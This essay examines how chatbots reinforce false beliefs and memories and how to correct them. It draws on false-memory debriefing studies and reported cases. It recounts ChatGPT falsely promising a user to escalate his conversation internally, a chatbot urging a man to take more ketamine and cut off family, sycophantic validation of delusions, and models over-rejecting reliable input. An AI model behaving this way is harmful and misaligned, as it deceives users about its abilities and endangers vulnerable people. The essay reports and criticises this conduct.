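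Good evidence could correct a model's errors even with the whole conversation still in place. When the model received trusted information about the question, its accuracy rose from 37% to 93%. But this information came from the same benchmark as the correct answers, and people rarely have evidence that good about their own childhood. All seven models were small and fairly old, so large current ones may recover more easily.

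### Fresh conversations, limits and warnings

The simplest remedy is therefore to ask again in a different chat. A commenter on the online essay *Folie à Machine* wants people to make a custom of checking any idea they have developed with a chatbot, using another model or at least "a fresh anonymous instance". Luthra's models correctly criticised the same claims when given them in isolation.

A chatbot with memory can carry information about the user into a new conversation. In the Meta researchers' tests, a single paragraph about an invented user increased inappropriate agreement, so she should turn memory off first. She should also leave out the first chatbot's praise and ask about the claim as if it were someone else's.

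Another danger is asking an AI repeatedly until it agrees. Hedrih reports that when researchers repeated a false statement within a conversation, some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it. Someone who asks such a model ten times and remembers only the two times it agreed has learned nothing about whether the statement is true. It is better to decide beforehand how many opinions to get and to count them all.

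Companies could limit the length of all conversations, because longer histories made some models worse at discouraging self-harm. But in the test that 404 Media reported, the safer models grew more cautious as a conversation went on, so a limit might end it just as the chatbot was becoming more careful. It could also leave someone without help in the middle of a crisis. Shnaidman's results suggest a less drastic option, replacing old messages with a neutral summary. For the woman with anxiety, the summary would keep her account of her symptoms and leave out the chatbot's speculation about them.

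Warnings are easy to add but probably have little effect. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, they reduced the danger without removing it, even though the simulated user reasoned perfectly. Real users may never read them. According to *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a psychiatry journal, consumer groups have complained that two companies' warnings were small and vaguely worded. The groups also accused the companies of letting chatbots pose as licensed therapists. A disclaimer is unlikely to work if the chatbot gives the user a licence number.

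A chatbot can also mislead people who are trying to report it. Allan Brooks spent nearly a month believing that he had to save the world while talking to ChatGPT. When he realised that something was wrong and wanted OpenAI to know, ChatGPT promised to "escalate this conversation internally", which it could not do. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, read more than a million words of their conversation and describes the incident in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). He advises companies not to let their products mislead users about what the products can do.

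He also found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Such tools might have let the company step in before Brooks worked out the truth himself. But one man's transcripts can't show how often the tools would also flag harmless conversations.

### Taking a false memory back

Prevention comes too late for people who already hold the false belief. The Irish team who repeated the mall experiment faced this problem after persuading most of their 123 participants that they had once got lost in a shop. Greene and colleagues report what happened when the participants were told the truth.

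At the end of the second interview, the interviewer explained that the research team had invented the story. She or he made clear that the relative had not, described the original experiment and explained how memory can go wrong. Three days later, a different researcher sent a survey, so that participants would not feel they had to please the interviewer. The answers changed as follows:

| | Before the explanation | Just after | Three days later |
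|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered getting lost | 14% | 11% | 6% |
| Believed it had happened | 52% | 7% | 8% |
| Either of these | 66% | 14% | 12% |

(Before the explanation, the interviewers asked about belief only if the participant did not remember the event. Afterwards, they asked everyone about both.)

Participants' belief in the event fell sharply within minutes, presumably because it had rested on a story that a parent turned out never to have told. The memories took longer to fade, especially the vivid ones. One participant thought the event felt real because they had spent so much time talking about it. Another still believed it had happened because "it's the type of thing that would have happened".

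Only six of the 101 people who answered the survey still remembered getting lost, and four of them no longer believed it had happened. The other two seemed to be remembering a different occasion, so they may really have got lost as children.

People can still remember an event after they stop believing it happened. The psychologist Jean Piaget had a vivid memory of a man trying to kidnap him as a child while his nanny fought the attacker off. He kept the image after learning that the nanny had made the story up. In *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, Clark, Nash and colleagues (2012) deliberately produced the same effect by using doctored videos to convince people that they had performed actions they had not. When the researchers revealed the deception, people's belief weakened but something like a memory remained. Someone recovering from a false memory may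 therefore have to accept that the image remains and stop treating it as evidence.

False memories seem to be harder to undo when the suggestion was heavier. After Oeberst and colleagues taught their participants how false memories form, 23% of those who had been under heavy pressure still reported a false memory. A year later, after a full explanation, about a quarter still remembered or accepted the false event.

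False memories formed in therapy are even harder to undo. The Irish researchers knew that the story was false because they had written it. A therapist who sincerely believed her client's memories cannot confess to inventing them, and often nobody else knows what happened. The participants in the Irish study had spent less than an hour on a small childhood mishap. Someone who has cut off her parents has far more to lose by changing her mind, which may be one reason so few people in Patihis and Pendergrast's survey had stopped believing their recovered memories.

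A chatbot's user may have the full text of what the helper said, which those clients lacked. If she finds in the logs that the chatbot mentioned her father before she did, she can see where the idea came from. This would not prove him innocent, but it would give her a reason to reconsider that doesn't depend on anyone's word.

### How to disagree

A correction should be specific. *Debriefing works* describes a study in which people saw made-up news stories about the pandemic. The researchers later showed each person the same stories, said they had made them up, and added a true statement about the subject, for instance that a contact-tracing app had no known link to the firm Cambridge Analytica. The paper reports that this corrected the false beliefs.

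Chatbots can deliver such corrections themselves. Costello and colleagues found that a later correction reversed the effect of a chatbot that had argued for a conspiracy theory. *AI Might Actually Change Minds About Conspiracy Theories* describes an earlier study in which people's belief in a conspiracy theory they had chosen fell by an average of 20% after three rounds of conversation with a chatbot. The effect lasted at least two months. The chatbot addressed the specific evidence each person found convincing, which seems to have made people feel heard.

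Delusions differ from ordinary mistaken opinions, though. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, has treated patients whose delusions chatbots had validated. Slashdot's *New Study Raises Concerns About AI Chatbots Fueling Delusional Thinking* quotes his warning to the Guardian that if you tell such people straight away that they are completely wrong, most likely "they'll withdraw from you and become more socially isolated". He recommends trying to understand where the belief comes from without encouraging it, but a chatbot may not be able to do that.

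Isolation is especially dangerous because other people are often the best check on the belief. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. A chatbot advised him to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family, and he did both. In such a case, a correction from the chatbot may not be enough. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) points out that the chatbot often becomes part of the delusion. Ms. A, who was looking for her dead brother, believed ChatGPT was testing her. If it had told her she was wrong, she might have taken this as part of the test.

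*AI induced psychosis* graded chatbots partly on how well they used gentle, open-ended questions instead of confronting the user. A commenter objected that this would train models to manipulate people, by pushing back only a little and never saying outright that an idea is wrong. This is a fair worry, because users should get a straight answer when they ask a direct question.

A chatbot can follow Morrin's advice and still give its opinion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) lists criteria for replies to people with signs of psychosis, including that a reply should not call the person or the belief delusional and should not validate the belief. Saying "that sounds very stressful" does not count as validating the belief. A chatbot could tell Ms. A that it has no messages from her brother and doesn't believe he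 left any, then say that she must miss him and ask when she last slept.

Morrin and a colleague have also proposed that people who have had psychosis write instructions for their chatbot while they are well. Ms. A could have told hers to suggest calling her psychiatrist if she mentioned her brother after a sleepless night. This sounds promising, but it is still a proposal and would not have helped before her first episode.

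### The cost of doubting everyone

A company worried about lawsuits might make its chatbot sceptical of everything. This would protect some people from false beliefs but seriously harm others. Many victims of abuse have been disbelieved before. A chatbot should not lecture a woman on false memory when she finally tells it what her uncle did, because she may not try again. The research on suggestion gives no reason to doubt a memory she has always had, and the chatbot should also listen to her if the memory came back without prompting.

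Automatic doubt is no better as evidence than automatic agreement. If a chatbot questions true and false claims equally often, its doubts have a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's mind, but they might. Suppose a man is 90% sure of something true, and he mistakenly thinks the chatbot is three times as likely to doubt a false claim as a true one. His odds of 9 to 1 fall to 3 to 1 after the first doubt and to 1 to 1 after the second, which leaves him only 50% sure even though the chatbot has given him no reasons.

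Models can already be too resistant to suggestions. In tests by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, Claude Opus 5 resisted most of the user's suggestions, but it also rejected most of those from a reliable source.

Heavy restrictions would also have drawbacks. The same psychiatric editorial that criticises chatbots, *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots*, describes a randomised trial in which Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy, reduced symptoms of depression significantly more than being on a waiting list. A waiting list is a weak comparison, but many people who turn to a chatbot have no therapist.

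Someone with an unusual idea needs a way to find out whether it is right. Suppose a factory worker tells a chatbot that a new solvent is making his colleagues ill, and that the managers say he is imagining it. The chatbot cannot know who is right, but it can ask when the symptoms began, whether people in other buildings have them too, and what he would expect to see if the solvent were harmless. It can also suggest that he talk to a doctor who specialises in workplace illness. The answers will help him convince other people if he is right, and if he is wrong, he may find out before he accuses anyone.
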